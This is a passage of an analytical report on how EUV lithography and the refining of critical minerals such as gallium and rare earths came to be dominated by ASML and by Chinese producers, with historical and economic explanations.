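To print finer lines with the same wavelength, ASML and ZEISS widened the cone of light. On a mirrored mask, a wider cone would make the incoming and reflected beams overlap. Tilting them further apart does not help, because the coatings reflect well only within about 11 degrees of the vertical. ZEISS solved this by shrinking the pattern eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other, which narrows the cone at the mask in the direction where the beams would overlap. As a result, a mask of the normal size covers only half the usual area on the wafer.

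| | Standard EUV | High-NA EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | NXE:3800E | EXE:5200B |
| Smallest half-pitch | 13 nm | 8 nm |
| Mirrors before the mask, excluding the collector | 4 | 3 |
| Reduction of the mask pattern | 4× | 4× and 8× |
| Largest area per exposure | 8.6 cm² | 4.3 cm² |
| Optics | 35,000 parts, 3.5 tonnes | over 65,000 parts, about 18 tonnes |
| Wafers per hour | 220 | 135 to 175 |

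The smaller field is awkward for large AI chips. An accelerator die of eight square centimetres fits into one standard exposure but not a High-NA one. Its designer would have to divide it into smaller dies, or the fab would have to join two exposures precisely. The depth of focus, the range of heights within which the image stays sharp, also falls to about a third, so the wafer has to be flatter.

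According to ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B*, its High-NA EUV machine can print features 1.7 times smaller than standard EUV can in one exposure, and pack transistors 2.9 times as densely. Standard EUV needs multipatterning for its finest layers, and High-NA can remove some of those passes. Chen (2026) reported in July, in *Intel qualifies High-NA EUV for Panther Lake*, that Intel was the first company to ship a high-volume processor with some layers made using High-NA. Cutress (2026) reports in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* that the yield of those layers matches that of standard EUV with several passes.

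ASML's figures for High-NA throughput differ. Its annual report gives 175 wafers an hour for the EXE:5200B. 凤凰网's *ASML：High NA EUV累计曝光超135万片晶圆，10台客户系统投运* (2026) reports that the company gave 135 at a conference in Taiwan in September 2026, with more than 180 to follow. The difference may be due to different dose assumptions. The discrepancy is small for the standard machine, for which the annual report specifies 220 wafers an hour, while ASML's chief executive mentions 230 in an interview in the same document.

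Es'kin and colleagues put the price of an immersion machine at about €50 million and that of a state-of-the-art EUV machine at over €300 million. Cutress puts a High-NA machine at $380 million. ASML raises its prices as its machines get faster. On its results call for 2025, management attributed a 39 per cent rise in EUV sales partly to the NXE:3800E, whose price rose in line with its throughput (Equibles, *Earnings Call Transcript*).

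### From a beam of light to a production machine

A company that can make EUV light is still far from having a lithography machine, and a machine that prints a good test pattern may still be useless in a fab. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and researchers in Albany, New York, used one to print full-sized test chips in 2008. Peter Kürz of ZEISS told World of Photonics that EUV machines processed only ten wafers an hour in 2014, when chipmakers needed 125 to make the technology economical. The first commercial products with EUV chips appeared in 2019. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) describes a Chinese start-up's light source as far below commercial requirements, which puts it at the earliest of these stages, making EUV light.

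Reliability was a separate obstacle from speed. Before TSMC could rely on EUV, it and ASML had to show that a machine could process 500 wafers a day for a month, according to Works in Progress. That averages 21 an hour, but it leaves little room for breakdowns in a machine with more than 100,000 parts. TRUMPF's *Next year there'll be smartphones with EUV chips* described uptime as rising towards 90 per cent just before the first products. At that level, a current standard machine would make about 4,750 wafer exposures a day, enough for fewer than 240 finished wafers if each chip had 20 EUV layers.

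ASML still has much to improve in its High-NA machines, although they share many parts with a machine it has sold for years. In September 2026 they were available 84 per cent of the time, and ASML aimed for 90 per cent by the end of the year and 93 per cent later. At 135 wafers an hour, 84 per cent availability allows about 2,700 exposures a day. Ten machines were running at four customers and had exposed 1.35 million wafers in all, up from about 400,000 at the end of 2025.

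### How much a rival would have to copy

A rival could choose a simpler design, such as Shintake's proposal for a machine with only two mirrors before the mask and two after it. Even if each mirror reflected only 65 per cent of the light, the four together would pass 18 per cent. A 20-watt source would then be enough for 100 wafers an hour, which would avoid the source-power problem that delayed ASML the longest. The machine would print a half-pitch of 24 nanometres, finer than immersion DUV but much coarser than ASML's 13. Shintake tested the optics only in simulation, with perfect mirrors. The advantage also disappears at finer resolutions. A related design in *High-NA In-Line Projector for EUV Lithography* (2025), with a numerical aperture of 0.7, needs twelve reflections and passes just 1.4 per cent of the light.

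The rival could also buy some of its parts, as ASML does. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, who account for roughly 80 per cent of the value of its materials and components. But the most demanding parts come from firms that developed them with ASML over decades, and a newcomer cut off from those firms would have to replace several of them at once. Meanwhile, ASML would keep improving its machines. It spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, some of it on making machines already in customers' fabs faster and more dependable, according to *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*.

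The specifications show how difficult the task is, but not how many years it would take. Even the people who built the machine misjudged this. Benschop once expected volume production in 2006, 13 years before it began. A rival could take less time than ASML did, because ASML spent years finding out whether EUV could work at all. A newcomer already knows that tin plasma, multilayer mirrors and a double laser pulse are good enough for mass production.

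## Historical evidence: how lithography went from many makers to one

For most of lithography's history, several companies made competing machines, and the leader rarely stayed ahead for long. ASML did not exist when the first commercial machines went on sale in the 1960s, and in 1990 it still had less than a tenth of the market. Its monopoly on EUV machines is recent, and its origins are unusually well documented.

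### Leaders that lost their place

For *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) collected the research costs and sales of every product development project in the industry between 1962 and 1986. They also interviewed more than a hundred people, including the senior design engineers of most projects.

The machines changed a great deal in those years. Contact aligners pressed the mask against the wafer, which could damage both. Proximity aligners held the mask slightly above it. Scanning projection machines used mirrors to cast an image of the mask onto the wafer, and steppers used a lens to expose the wafer one area at a time. A second generation of steppers had larger lenses and aligned each area separately. A different firm led each generation:

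| Generation | Leading firm | Share of sales to 1986 | Previous leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Cobilt | 44% | none listed |
| Proximity aligner | Canon | 67% | none listed |
| Scanning projection | Perkin-Elmer | 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA | 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon | 70% | GCA, 12% |

The last row is provisional, because second-generation steppers had not been on sale for long.

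In nearly every case the old leader had invested heavily in the new generation, so neglect does not explain its fall. Henderson and Clark distinguish knowledge of a machine's components from knowledge of how the components affect one another, which they call architectural knowledge. Each new generation kept most of the familiar components but changed the relationships between them. Engineers had built their departments and habits around the old relationships and did not notice the changes.

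Their main example is Kasper Instruments, which supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. In a contact aligner, the mechanism that sets the gap only separates the mask and wafer while they are being lined up, so its precision hardly matters, but in a proximity aligner it determines how sharp the image is. Kasper sold a proximity aligner with a slightly modified version of the old mechanism, and when customers complained, it blamed their processing. When Canon brought out a much better machine, Kasper's engineers examined it and concluded that it was a copy of theirs. GCA later said that Nikon's stepper was a copy of its own.

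This explanation relies partly on interviews with people who already knew who had won. Kasper also had trouble with manufacturing and changed its top managers several times. In *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, Henderson (1993) considers a rival economic theory that newcomers win because they have more to gain from investing in a radical innovation. Henderson argues that tests of that theory can mislead if they leave out organisational failure.

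In *Upstream, Downstream in an Innovation Ecosystem* (Tuck School of Business), Adner and Kapoor studied when firms benefit from being early to a new technology. They followed 33 firms through nine generations of lithography from 1962 to 2005. To measure how hard each generation was to develop, they counted articles in a trade journal about its technical problems. They separated problems with the lens and light source, which the machine maker builds in, from problems with the mask and resist, which the chipmaker adds.

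On average, each year's delay in entering a generation was associated with a market share about 14 per cent lower, so a share of 30 per cent would become 26. Entering early helped more when the lens and light source were difficult, because the first firm gained experience that others could not quickly copy. It helped less when masks and resists were difficult, because the leader had to wait for them while its rivals caught up, and in the hardest cases it gave no advantage. Firms that made their own lenses also tended to have larger shares, and the benefit grew as a generation matured.

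Article counts are an indirect measure, and the data stop before EUV. The result still suggests that the first firm to overcome the last big obstacle to EUV, the light source, should have gained a large advantage, because the light source is part of the machine. EUV also needed new masks and resists, which should have reduced that advantage.

### How ASML overtook Nikon and Canon

Philips, the Dutch electronics company, and ASM International, a maker of chip equipment, set up ASML in 1984. Its first machine moved the wafer with oil pressure, leaked and sold badly. In 1988, Philips considered closing the company. According to Works in Progress, the machine that rescued it, the PAS 5500 of 1991, was less precise than Nikon's but was built from units that technicians could replace quickly. That helped persuade IBM to buy the machine.

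Nikon and Canon together had 70 to 75 per cent of the world market until around 1995. ASML's share rose from 14 per cent that year to about 30 per cent in 2000 and more than 50 per cent in 2002, according to Chuma's *Increasing Complexity and Limits of Organization in the Microlithography Industry*. Many Japanese specialists thought the setback was temporary and blamed it on the decline of Japanese chipmakers, who were Nikon's and Canon's natural customers.

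Chuma tested this idea with annual data from 1986 to 2003. Nikon's share moved with Japan's share of world chip sales, but it also fell when DUV machines became dominant in 1998, while ASML's rose. The decline of Japanese chipmakers was therefore only part of the cause. But with at most 18 observations per firm, the test cannot separate the effect of DUV from the effects of other changes around 1998.

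Chuma's explanation is that the machines had become too complex for any small group of engineers to understand. An ASML machine from 2000 had more than six times as many processors as one from 1989. ASML divided its designs into modules early in development, while the divisions were still provisional, so outside engineers could see how their work affected the rest of the machine. Chuma calls this benefit "interim modularity". The finished machine still needed weeks of adjustment after assembly, so it was not modular in the way a personal computer is.

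ASML also placed early machines at IMEC, a Belgian research centre where competing firms can test equipment without revealing their secrets. One IMEC project that began in 1999 included seven researchers from ASML, 17 from resist makers and 13 from chipmakers. From the mid-1990s, ASML and its partners increasingly wrote conference papers with other firms, while Nikon and Canon mostly published alone.

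Joint papers are weak evidence of how a company designs machines. Nikon and Canon also had fewer potential partners, because Japanese chipmakers kept their development work closed to equipment makers until shortly before Chuma's study. But in both this explanation and Henderson and Clark's, the winning firm was the one that best understood how the parts of the machine worked together.

Immersion lithography widened ASML's lead. In the early 2000s Nikon tried to move from 193-nanometre light to 157, which required lenses of calcium fluoride, a brittle crystal that was hard to polish. Burn Lin, a researcher at TSMC, advised ASML to keep the old wavelength and put water under the lens. By 2005, when Nikon gave up on 157 nanometres, ASML had 53 per cent of the market and could charge $55 million for a machine when Nikon charged $30 million. Chuma records that ASML installed a 157-nanometre machine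 at IMEC in 2004, so it had backed both approaches, although Works in Progress credits its partnerships with keeping it out of 157-nanometre lithography.

### EUV research and who could join it, 1984–1999

EUV began in Japan and the United States, when few experts thought it would work. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT started to consider it for chipmaking in 1984. When he presented an image in 1986, the audience did not seem to believe him, according to VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. That year, AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed similar research to the US government. The reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need features as small as 100 nanometres, which is about eight times the width of the lines EUV machines now print.

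Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory proposed a complete system in 1988, drawing on its work on laser fusion. Intel approved $200 million for its own EUV research in 1992, and a national programme followed in 1994. Budget cuts at the Department of Energy then ended government funding for the programme.

In 1997 Intel led the creation of a company, EUV LLC, to keep the work going. The new company committed $250 million to three national laboratories (Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley) and paid the full cost of their EUV research. Linden, Mowery and Ziedonis (2000), in *National Technology Policy in Global Markets*, describe the contract as one of the most ambitious ever made between federal laboratories and private firms. EUV LLC's members gained rights to the resulting inventions and the first chance to buy the machines. An industry task force still ranked EUV fourth in 1997, behind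 methods that used X-rays, electrons and ions.

Silicon Valley Group, an American firm with about 5 per cent of the market, was the only established lithography maker among the first members. Intel and the other chipmakers did not want to depend on such a small supplier. Nikon and Canon were the obvious alternatives, but the US government kept them out because it feared Japanese competition. ASML, a Dutch firm, had about 20 per cent of the market.

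ASML also had its own research to offer. In 1998 it had formed a consortium called EUCLIDES with Zeiss and the British firm Oxford Instruments, partly funded by the European Commission. The group worked on mirrors, coatings and stages that could operate in a vacuum. Japan started a government-funded programme the same year.

EUV LLC admitted ASML in 1999. In return, ASML agreed to share technology from EUCLIDES, build a factory in the United States and buy 55 per cent of its components from American suppliers. VerWey argues that the purchasing requirement ensured that EUV machines would contain enough American parts to fall under US export controls. Works in Progress describes the promised site as a research centre and reports that nobody enforced the purchasing requirement. If so, today's machines contain American parts more because ASML chose those suppliers than because the agreement required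 it.

### From several contenders to one, 2000–2019

ASML offered to buy Silicon Valley Group in 2000, and the US government approved the purchase in 2001 after a long national security review. The deal made ASML the largest lithography company in the world and the only machine maker left in EUV LLC. It also helped ASML sell to Intel, which had bought its machines from Silicon Valley Group and lobbied for the sale. VerWey calls Silicon Valley Group America's last lithography supplier, although Chuma's later fieldwork included a Californian maker, Ultratech.

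Other contenders left one at a time. The table gives the dates and reasons reported by VerWey. The information on the 157-nanometre project and Silicon Valley Group's finances comes from Works in Progress.

| Date | Who left | What they gave up | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Canon | X-ray lithography | It moved the research to EUV |
| 2001 | ASML and Applied Materials | Electron projection | It was slow and had less room for improvement than EUV |
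| 2001 | Silicon Valley Group | Its independence | It ran short of cash |
| By 2004 | Northrop Grumman | EUV light sources | It dropped the work after buying TRW, which had done it for EUV LLC |
| 2005 | Nikon | Electron projection and 157-nanometre light | The first was too slow and the second needed impractical lenses |
| 2009 | Canon | EUV | It could not solve the technical problems |
| 2011 | Nikon | EUV | Development costs kept rising |

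EUV LLC closed in 2004 after building a working prototype. By then engineers had found ways to print finer features with DUV, so chipmakers needed EUV less urgently. In 2005 a conference keynote speaker predicted that nobody would ever make a profit from an EUV wafer. The US defence research agency DARPA ended its lithography programme that year, after spending about $1 billion over 14 years.

Intel tried to keep a second lithography supplier. In 2003 it bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to commit Nikon to EUV, and it put $20 million into Cymer, the Californian light-source maker. Nikon reported in 2007 that it was about to ship two EUV machines. It conceded in its 2013 annual report that progress had not gone to plan, and its later reports did not mention EUV.

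In 2001 ASML and Nikon were taking orders at $15 million to $20 million per machine. When ASML delivered its first pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010, the price was $120 million. ASML was by then short of money for development, and in 2012 it sold 23 per cent of itself to its three largest customers. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC $1 billion each. The money also helped ASML buy Cymer for $2.5 billion, a deal it completed in 2013.

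ASML shipped its first production EUV machine that year, but the light source was still too weak for mass production. Samsung and TSMC brought out the first products with chips made with EUV in 2019. Intel had paid for more of the early research than any other company, but it did not use EUV in production until 2023, after years of trouble with its manufacturing processes.

### How the supplier base closed to rivals

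Zeiss used to supply more than one lithography company, including GCA, the American stepper maker that Nikon displaced. According to Chuma, GCA and Hitachi left the business partly because they relied on outside lens makers, especially Zeiss. Buying lenses from Zeiss was therefore not enough to succeed, and ASML needed a closer relationship with Zeiss than those firms had.

By the early 2000s ASML and Zeiss had an exclusive alliance that covered research, design, manufacturing and pricing. ASML lent Zeiss money, including an interest-free loan that Zeiss repaid in lenses. Philips let ASML use its lithography patents without charge. Chuma concludes that if Zeiss and Philips are counted as part of ASML, then ASML was organised much like Nikon and Canon, which made their own lenses. This helps reconcile ASML's success with Adner and Kapoor's finding that firms that made their own lenses did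 better.

ASML later bought 24.9 per cent of Zeiss's semiconductor business. The stake does not give ASML control, but it does give it a share of the profits from mirrors it has helped to pay for, and it makes Zeiss less likely to develop optics for a competitor. A vice chairman of TRUMPF, which makes the drive lasers, has described his firm and ASML as "virtually merged", even though ASML does not own TRUMPF.

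The purchase of Cymer affected rivals more directly. In the mid-2000s Cymer was the main supplier of DUV lasers to Nikon, Canon and ASML. After the purchase, anyone who wanted to build a competing machine would have had to buy lasers from ASML's subsidiary or from a smaller supplier such as Gigaphoton in Japan. ASML also now owned the firm that had worked with it longest on producing EUV light from tin droplets.

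Most suppliers are more open to rivals than these cases suggest. ASML prefers its suppliers to earn no more than a quarter of their revenue from it, so that a fall in chip demand does not ruin them. A supplier with other customers could in principle sell to an ASML rival too.

### Research in many countries, a product from one company

VerWey also examined the publications cited in *EUV Lithography*, a standard handbook from the optics society SPIE. It cites 1,035 papers on EUV by more than 2,800 people. The handbook's history of the field up to 1996 names about 300 important contributors. Roughly 225 of them worked in the United States, 45 in Japan and only 30 in Europe, the region that ended up with the monopoly.

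Those national figures come from one participant's list and stop in 1996, before ASML became prominent. Evidence that research stayed international afterwards is less precise. The United States, Japan and Europe each had a consortium, and from 1999 the three took turns hosting an annual workshop. A Web of Science search found an average of 248 papers a year between 1997 and 2017, so the handbook covers only part of the literature.

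Much of the published research on EUV covers masks, resists and optics, while relatively little covers the light source. VerWey suggests that companies kept their light-source research secret. A newcomer can therefore learn a good deal about EUV from published papers, but least about the light source, which delayed ASML the most.

### Which explanation fits the dates

ASML's skill and patience partly explain how it became the only maker of EUV machines. It kept developing EUV when others stopped, but it could afford to because immersion machines had given it about two-thirds of the lithography market by 2010. Nikon also worked on EUV for years, but had less income to fund it.

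Public science made EUV possible but did not determine which company would sell it. Silicon Valley Group had access to the national laboratories from the start and still ran out of money. The customers' 2012 investment in ASML explains how the company finished the machine, and perhaps why nobody came back to compete. It does not explain why the other contenders failed, because Canon and Nikon had already dropped out.

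The US government's decision to exclude Japanese firms fits the timing better. A former head of EUV LLC later wrote that the exclusion prevented strong competition from developing. But the Japanese government supported Nikon and Canon, and the Japanese and American programmes exchanged technical results in 2001. Nobody can say whether membership would have kept either company competing. VerWey gives most weight to Intel, which argued for ASML's admission, supported its purchase of Silicon Valley Group and preferred whichever supplier could deliver first.

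Because these causes overlapped and EUV is a single case, the history shows that the combination was enough to produce a monopoly, but not which parts were necessary. It also does not prove that the technology could support only one maker, which depends on costs and the size of the market.

ASML's position may not be permanent, since earlier leaders lost theirs. Nikon, for example, led the world market by 1990 and lost its lead about a decade later. But ASML has already survived the kinds of changes that displaced earlier leaders, because it introduced immersion, EUV and High-NA machines itself. Customers of Perkin-Elmer or GCA could also switch to another company with a better machine, while EUV customers have no such alternative.

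The firms that displaced a leader did so with a new design, usually one that rearranged familiar optical parts. More radical alternatives, such as X-ray and electron-beam machines, never became the main tools of mass production, while optical lithography had what Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, calls an "unexpectedly long old age". This record suggests that a challenger to ASML would have a better chance with a new arrangement of mirrors and light source that ASML's engineers underestimate than with a close copy of ASML's machine or a complete break with optics.

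## Economic analysis: why lithography and mineral refining support so few producers

ASML's history does not show whether the market could support a second maker of EUV machines. That depends on what it costs to stay in the business and how much chipmakers spend on lithography. Mineral refining needs a separate explanation, because its chemistry is decades old, firms in several countries once used it, and a gallium plant costs far less than a lithography programme. A new machine maker has to finance years of research before it sells anything, whereas a new gallium producer can buy the equipment but risks a collapse in the metal's price before the plant has paid for itself.

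### How many firms could pay ASML's research bill

Research is a sunk cost, meaning a firm cannot recover the money if it leaves the market. The cost also depends little on output. Designing a wafer stage costs about the same whether the firm sells ten machines or a hundred, so the firm with the most sales has the lowest research cost per machine.

In the first half of 2026, ASML had sales of €18.1 billion and a gross profit (what remains after production costs) of €9.7 billion (ASML, 2026). It sold 170 machines, 17 of them second-hand, and earned €5.3 billion from servicing and upgrading machines already in fabs. It spent €1.2 billion on research and development in the first quarter (ASML, *Q1 2026 financial results*, 2026) and €1.3 billion in the second (ASML, *Q2 2026 financial results*, 2026), or about €15 million in total for each machine sold. The same spending would come to about €29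 million per machine if ASML had sold half as many, and €44 million if it had sold a third as many.

Suppose several identical firms split ASML's sales equally and each spent as much on research as ASML does. Their accounts for the half-year would look like this:

| Number of firms | Gross profit of each | Left after €2.5 billion of research | Price cut that would leave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
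| 1 | €9.7 billion | €7.2 billion | 40% |
| 2 | €4.8 billion | €2.3 billion | 26% |
| 3 | €3.2 billion | €0.7 billion | 12% |
| 4 | €2.4 billion | −€0.1 billion | none |

Three firms with equal shares of the market could each cover the research bill at today's prices, but four would fall slightly short. Competition among three firms would probably lower prices, and a 12 per cent cut would eliminate what they had left after paying for research. A newcomer would also earn less than an equal share, because it would have no machines in fabs to service. With a third of machine sales, no service revenue and ASML's average margin, its gross profit would be €2.3 billion, less than the research bill. With half of machine sales, it would be €3.4 billion.

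The calculation is rough because it combines EUV with DUV, leaves out administrative costs and assumes that a smaller firm could build machines as cheaply as ASML. The result also depends on market conditions. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, reports a gross margin of 57.5 per cent for the third quarter, which implies a gross profit of €6.7 billion. If research spending stayed near €1.3 billion, that profit would cover it five times over. ASML also expects its planned capacity to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, so a second supplier would have potential customers. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) links the shortfall to AI.

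The bigger obstacle is the money a newcomer has to spend before its first sale. If it spent €2.5 billion a year for ten years, half of ASML's current rate, and its investors required a 10 per cent annual return, it would owe them about €40 billion by the end. The return on that sum alone would be €4 billion a year. The newcomer would then have to match ASML's research spending to keep up. If it won half of ASML's business at today's prices, it would have €4.7 billion a year left and would need about 20 years to repay its investors. With a third, it would have €1.5 billion a year left, less than the annual return it owed, and could never repay them.

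At a required return of 5 per cent, an entrant that won half the business would repay its investment in about eight years, but one that won a third would still not quite cover the annual return. ASML could also respond by cutting prices. Its research is already paid for, and it could roughly halve its prices and still cover its production costs. The market could probably sustain two or three established makers, but a private investor would have little reason to finance the second one. A government that did not need a return on its money would face a much lower barrier.

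The market for dry DUV lithography is consistent with this explanation. Nikon gave up on EUV but still has a large share of the dry DUV market, where it paid for most of the research long ago.

### Learning by doing

Learning by doing is the fall in unit cost that comes with production experience. Economists usually write it as:

c = v × E^γ

Here c is the unit cost, E is experience (accumulated output), v is a constant for each firm, and γ is a negative number. Each doubling of experience multiplies the unit cost by 2^γ, and the learning rate is the percentage by which the cost falls. If the learning rate is 20 per cent, a firm with an eighth of the leader's experience is three doublings behind, and its unit cost is 95 per cent higher.

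This can create a monopoly even without research costs, because the firm that produces the most also learns fastest. But a monopoly may not form if a firm's costs rise as it expands or if its experience leaks to rivals.

For years the standard learning rate for chips was 28 per cent. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, traced that figure to government reports that relied partly on prices in a 1976 Morgan Stanley newsletter and did not adjust for anything else that might have lowered those prices. They based their own estimate on 32 firms' quarterly shipments of seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992. The learning came from reducing defects. Early in a chip's life as much as 90 per cent of output could be defective, and with experience the proportion could fall below 10 per cent.

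"Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry" (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) found an average learning rate of 20 per cent among memory chip makers. A firm learned about three times as much from an extra unit of its own output as from an extra unit of a rival's, whether or not the rival was in the same country. Experience with one generation of memory chips gave little help with the next.

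Leakage on that scale greatly reduces a newcomer's cost disadvantage. Suppose the leader has made eight chips for every one of the newcomer's, and each firm learns 30 per cent as much from a rival's chip as from one of its own. The newcomer's costs are then 33 per cent higher than the leader's, compared with 95 per cent higher without leakage.

Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, studied foundries instead of memory makers. They used 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019, in which chip designers reported what they had paid for wafers. The survey covers about a fifth of the wafers made for firms without their own fabs. In the version revised in February 2026, the learning rate depends heavily on what the researchers allow to count as experience:

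| What counts as experience | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The foundry's own output with the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Also its output with other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Also other countries' output with the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

The researchers prefer the last estimate, in which a foundry learns about seven times as much from an extra unit of its own output as from one made abroad. But there is so much foreign output that the foundry probably learns more from it in total.

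The intervals understate the uncertainty in these results. NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024), a summary of the first version, gave 3.4 and 4.7 per cent for the first two rows, using data that ended in 2015. Neither research team had cost data, so both inferred costs from prices, using assumptions about how firms compete. Goldberg and colleagues also knew only which country supplied each wafer, so they treated each country as a single firm. Their evidence for learning across borders is that latecomers such as China started at lower prices than the leaders had. They acknowledge that China's subsidies for early production could also have lowered its starting prices, but other latecomers show the same pattern.

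The leader can also use learning to keep rivals behind, by giving up profit early to gain experience sooner. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that Taiwan's foundries would have charged about 9 per cent more if they had ignored the benefit of future experience. Nothing in ASML's margins suggests that it prices its machines this way, and it has little reason to without an EUV competitor.

Nobody has published a comparable learning rate for lithography machines, and the chip estimates do not apply directly to them. A fab makes millions of chips a year, but ASML sells only a few hundred machines, so chip output and machine output double at very different speeds. The leakage of knowledge between firms may also work against a new machine maker. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that equipment suppliers, including ASML, carry knowledge from one foundry to another. If so, ASML learns from every fab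 that uses its machines, which a firm with no machines in fabs cannot do.

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes chipmakers' learning to deliberate work on yields rather than to production volume itself. Some of this knowledge is specific to the site where engineers developed the process, and is lost when they move the process elsewhere. A fab that replaced its lithography machines would probably also lose some of what its engineers had learned.

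### Why chipmakers hesitate to try a new machine

Bown and Wang (2024) put the cost of a new fab at around $20 billion. Spread over five years, that is about $11 million a day, whether or not the fab produces anything. If a newcomer's machines delayed production by three months, the idle fab would cost $1 billion. Ten EUV machines cost more than €3 billion, so the delay would use up most of the saving from a one-third discount, before counting lost sales or dissatisfied customers.

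Chipmakers' past behaviour fits this reasoning. Intel and others thought Silicon Valley Group was too small to rely on for EUV, and TSMC wanted a month of steady production from ASML's machine first.

A chipmaker could limit the risk by trying a new machine on a single undemanding layer, but it would then buy too few machines to pay for the newcomer's research. Every chipmaker would benefit from a second supplier, but each would prefer a competitor to test the first machines. In 2012 ASML's three largest customers solved a similar problem by investing in the company together. They would have to do the same for a rival, and accept years of extra cost before the rival could offer them lower prices.

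### Gallium depends on aluminium

Gallium has none of these research costs. It comes from refineries that make alumina, the oxide from which smelters produce aluminium. The refiners treat crushed bauxite with hot caustic soda, which dissolves the aluminium and much of the gallium, a chemically similar metal. They filter out the solid waste, cool the liquor and add seed crystals, on which the aluminium compound settles. Much of the gallium stays in the liquor, which the refiners reuse, so it builds up from one cycle to the next.

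A refinery needs extra equipment to recover the gallium. It typically passes some of the liquor through a resin that binds gallium, washes the gallium off and uses an electric current to deposit it as metal. Other plants purify the metal further for use in chips. A refinery without this equipment produces just as much alumina, and its gallium ends up in the waste or as a trace in the product.

A refinery that makes a million tonnes of alumina a year from 2.5 million tonnes of average bauxite takes in about 125 tonnes of gallium with the ore. If it recovered 40 per cent of that gallium, it would produce 50 tonnes a year, more than 5 per cent of the world's output in 2025. Fewer than 20 such refineries could therefore supply the world.

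A higher gallium price therefore has little effect on how much alumina the world makes. At illustrative prices of $500 a kilogram for gallium and $400 a tonne for alumina, an extra tonne of alumina would bring in $400 and the gallium recovered with it $25, so the refinery would base its output on the alumina price. Much higher gallium prices would make gallium a larger share of the refinery's income, but making more alumina would still be a poor way to get more gallium because so much is already wasted.

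When the gallium price rises, plants that already have recovery equipment can run it harder, up to its capacity, and other refineries can install it, which takes years. Akimitsu, in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites an assessment that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium production. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium, because their refineries lack the equipment. Gallium's dependence on alumina matters more for a fall in supply than for a rise. If aluminium demand fell and refineries closed, gallium supply could fall even while the gallium price was rising.

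### How other materials differ

The supply of germanium from zinc also responds weakly to price. Smelters treat zinc ore for the zinc, and the germanium collects in residues that they can process or discard. A higher germanium price makes it worth treating more residue, but nobody mines much more zinc for it. Supply from coal can respond more directly, because some Chinese lignite contains so much germanium that producers can burn it mainly to collect the germanium from the ash. Refiners then treat germanium from both sources in the same way, turning it into a liquid chloride, distilling it to remove impurities and converting it to oxide and then metal.

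Rare earths have ores of their own, but they occur together and are hard to separate. Refiners dissolve the ore concentrate and mix the solution with an organic solvent that takes up some rare earths slightly more readily than others. They let the two liquids separate, then repeat the process. If each stage doubles the ratio between two neighbouring elements, separating an even mixture into products of 99.9 per cent purity takes at least 20 stages. If each stage raises the ratio by only 50 per cent, the minimum is about 34. Real plants need more stages because they draw off product as they go and must separate many pairs of elements, so a full plant can have hundreds of tanks.

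The owner of such a plant also has to sell the elements in roughly the proportions found in the ore. A shortage of yttrium may raise its price, but producing more of it also means producing more cerium and lanthanum, which are often in surplus. Running the plant also takes skill, because a change at one stage gradually affects all the others. Akimitsu argues that Chinese refiners are far ahead on this learning curve, but doesn't estimate the learning rate.

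The deposit matters most for high-purity quartz. Processors can crush quartz, remove grains of other minerals and wash the surfaces with acid, but they cannot easily remove aluminium or titanium atoms from inside the quartz crystals. A newcomer must therefore start with unusually pure quartz, since better equipment will not make up for an ordinary deposit.

| Material | Main obstacle for a new producer | Effect of a higher price |
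|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Recovery equipment and a buyer at a stable price | More recovery, hardly any more alumina |
| Germanium from zinc | The same, plus access to suitable residues | More recovery, hardly any more zinc |
| Germanium from coal | Coal with enough germanium | More coal burned for its germanium |
| Rare earths | Separation skill, waste disposal and buyers for every element | More mining and refining, after years |
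| High-purity quartz | A suitable deposit | More output from the few good deposits |

### Why refineries closed outside China

Low prices are the best-documented cause of concentration in gallium production. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal appeared, according to Akimitsu. Each closure made sense for the owner, but together they left almost all production in China. The closures do not show why the Chinese metal was cheaper.

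Electricity prices explain part of the difference for energy-intensive materials. Smelting a tonne of silicon takes about 12 megawatt-hours of electricity, so a price rise of $50 per megawatt-hour adds about $600 to the cost. Akimitsu reports that Western silicon smelters closed when power prices rose. Making synthetic graphite also requires cheap electricity, and China's share of battery-grade synthetic graphite is 91 to 94 per cent, higher than its share of mined graphite. Replacing a mined material with a manufactured one can therefore increase dependence on China.

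Environmental rules matter most for rare earths, whose ores often contain radioactive thorium and whose separation produces large amounts of waste water. The separation plant at Mountain Pass in California, once the world's main source of rare earths, stopped work in 1998 after its waste-water pipeline leaked, and the mine closed in 2002. Chinese competition had lowered prices by then, so it is unclear whether the plant would have survived either the environmental problems or the low prices alone. But higher environmental costs do make a plant less able to withstand low prices.

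Scale gives an existing producer lower costs per tonne, especially in rare earths, where a plant needs its long chain of tanks even when it runs below capacity. But scale alone cannot explain China's dominance in gallium. China's 900 tonnes a year come from about 16 plants, each averaging 56 tonnes, or 6 per cent of world output. If the market can support 16 plants in China, it could support some of them elsewhere. The small size of the market is a bigger obstacle to new producers, because one large new plant could lower the price for everyone, including itself.

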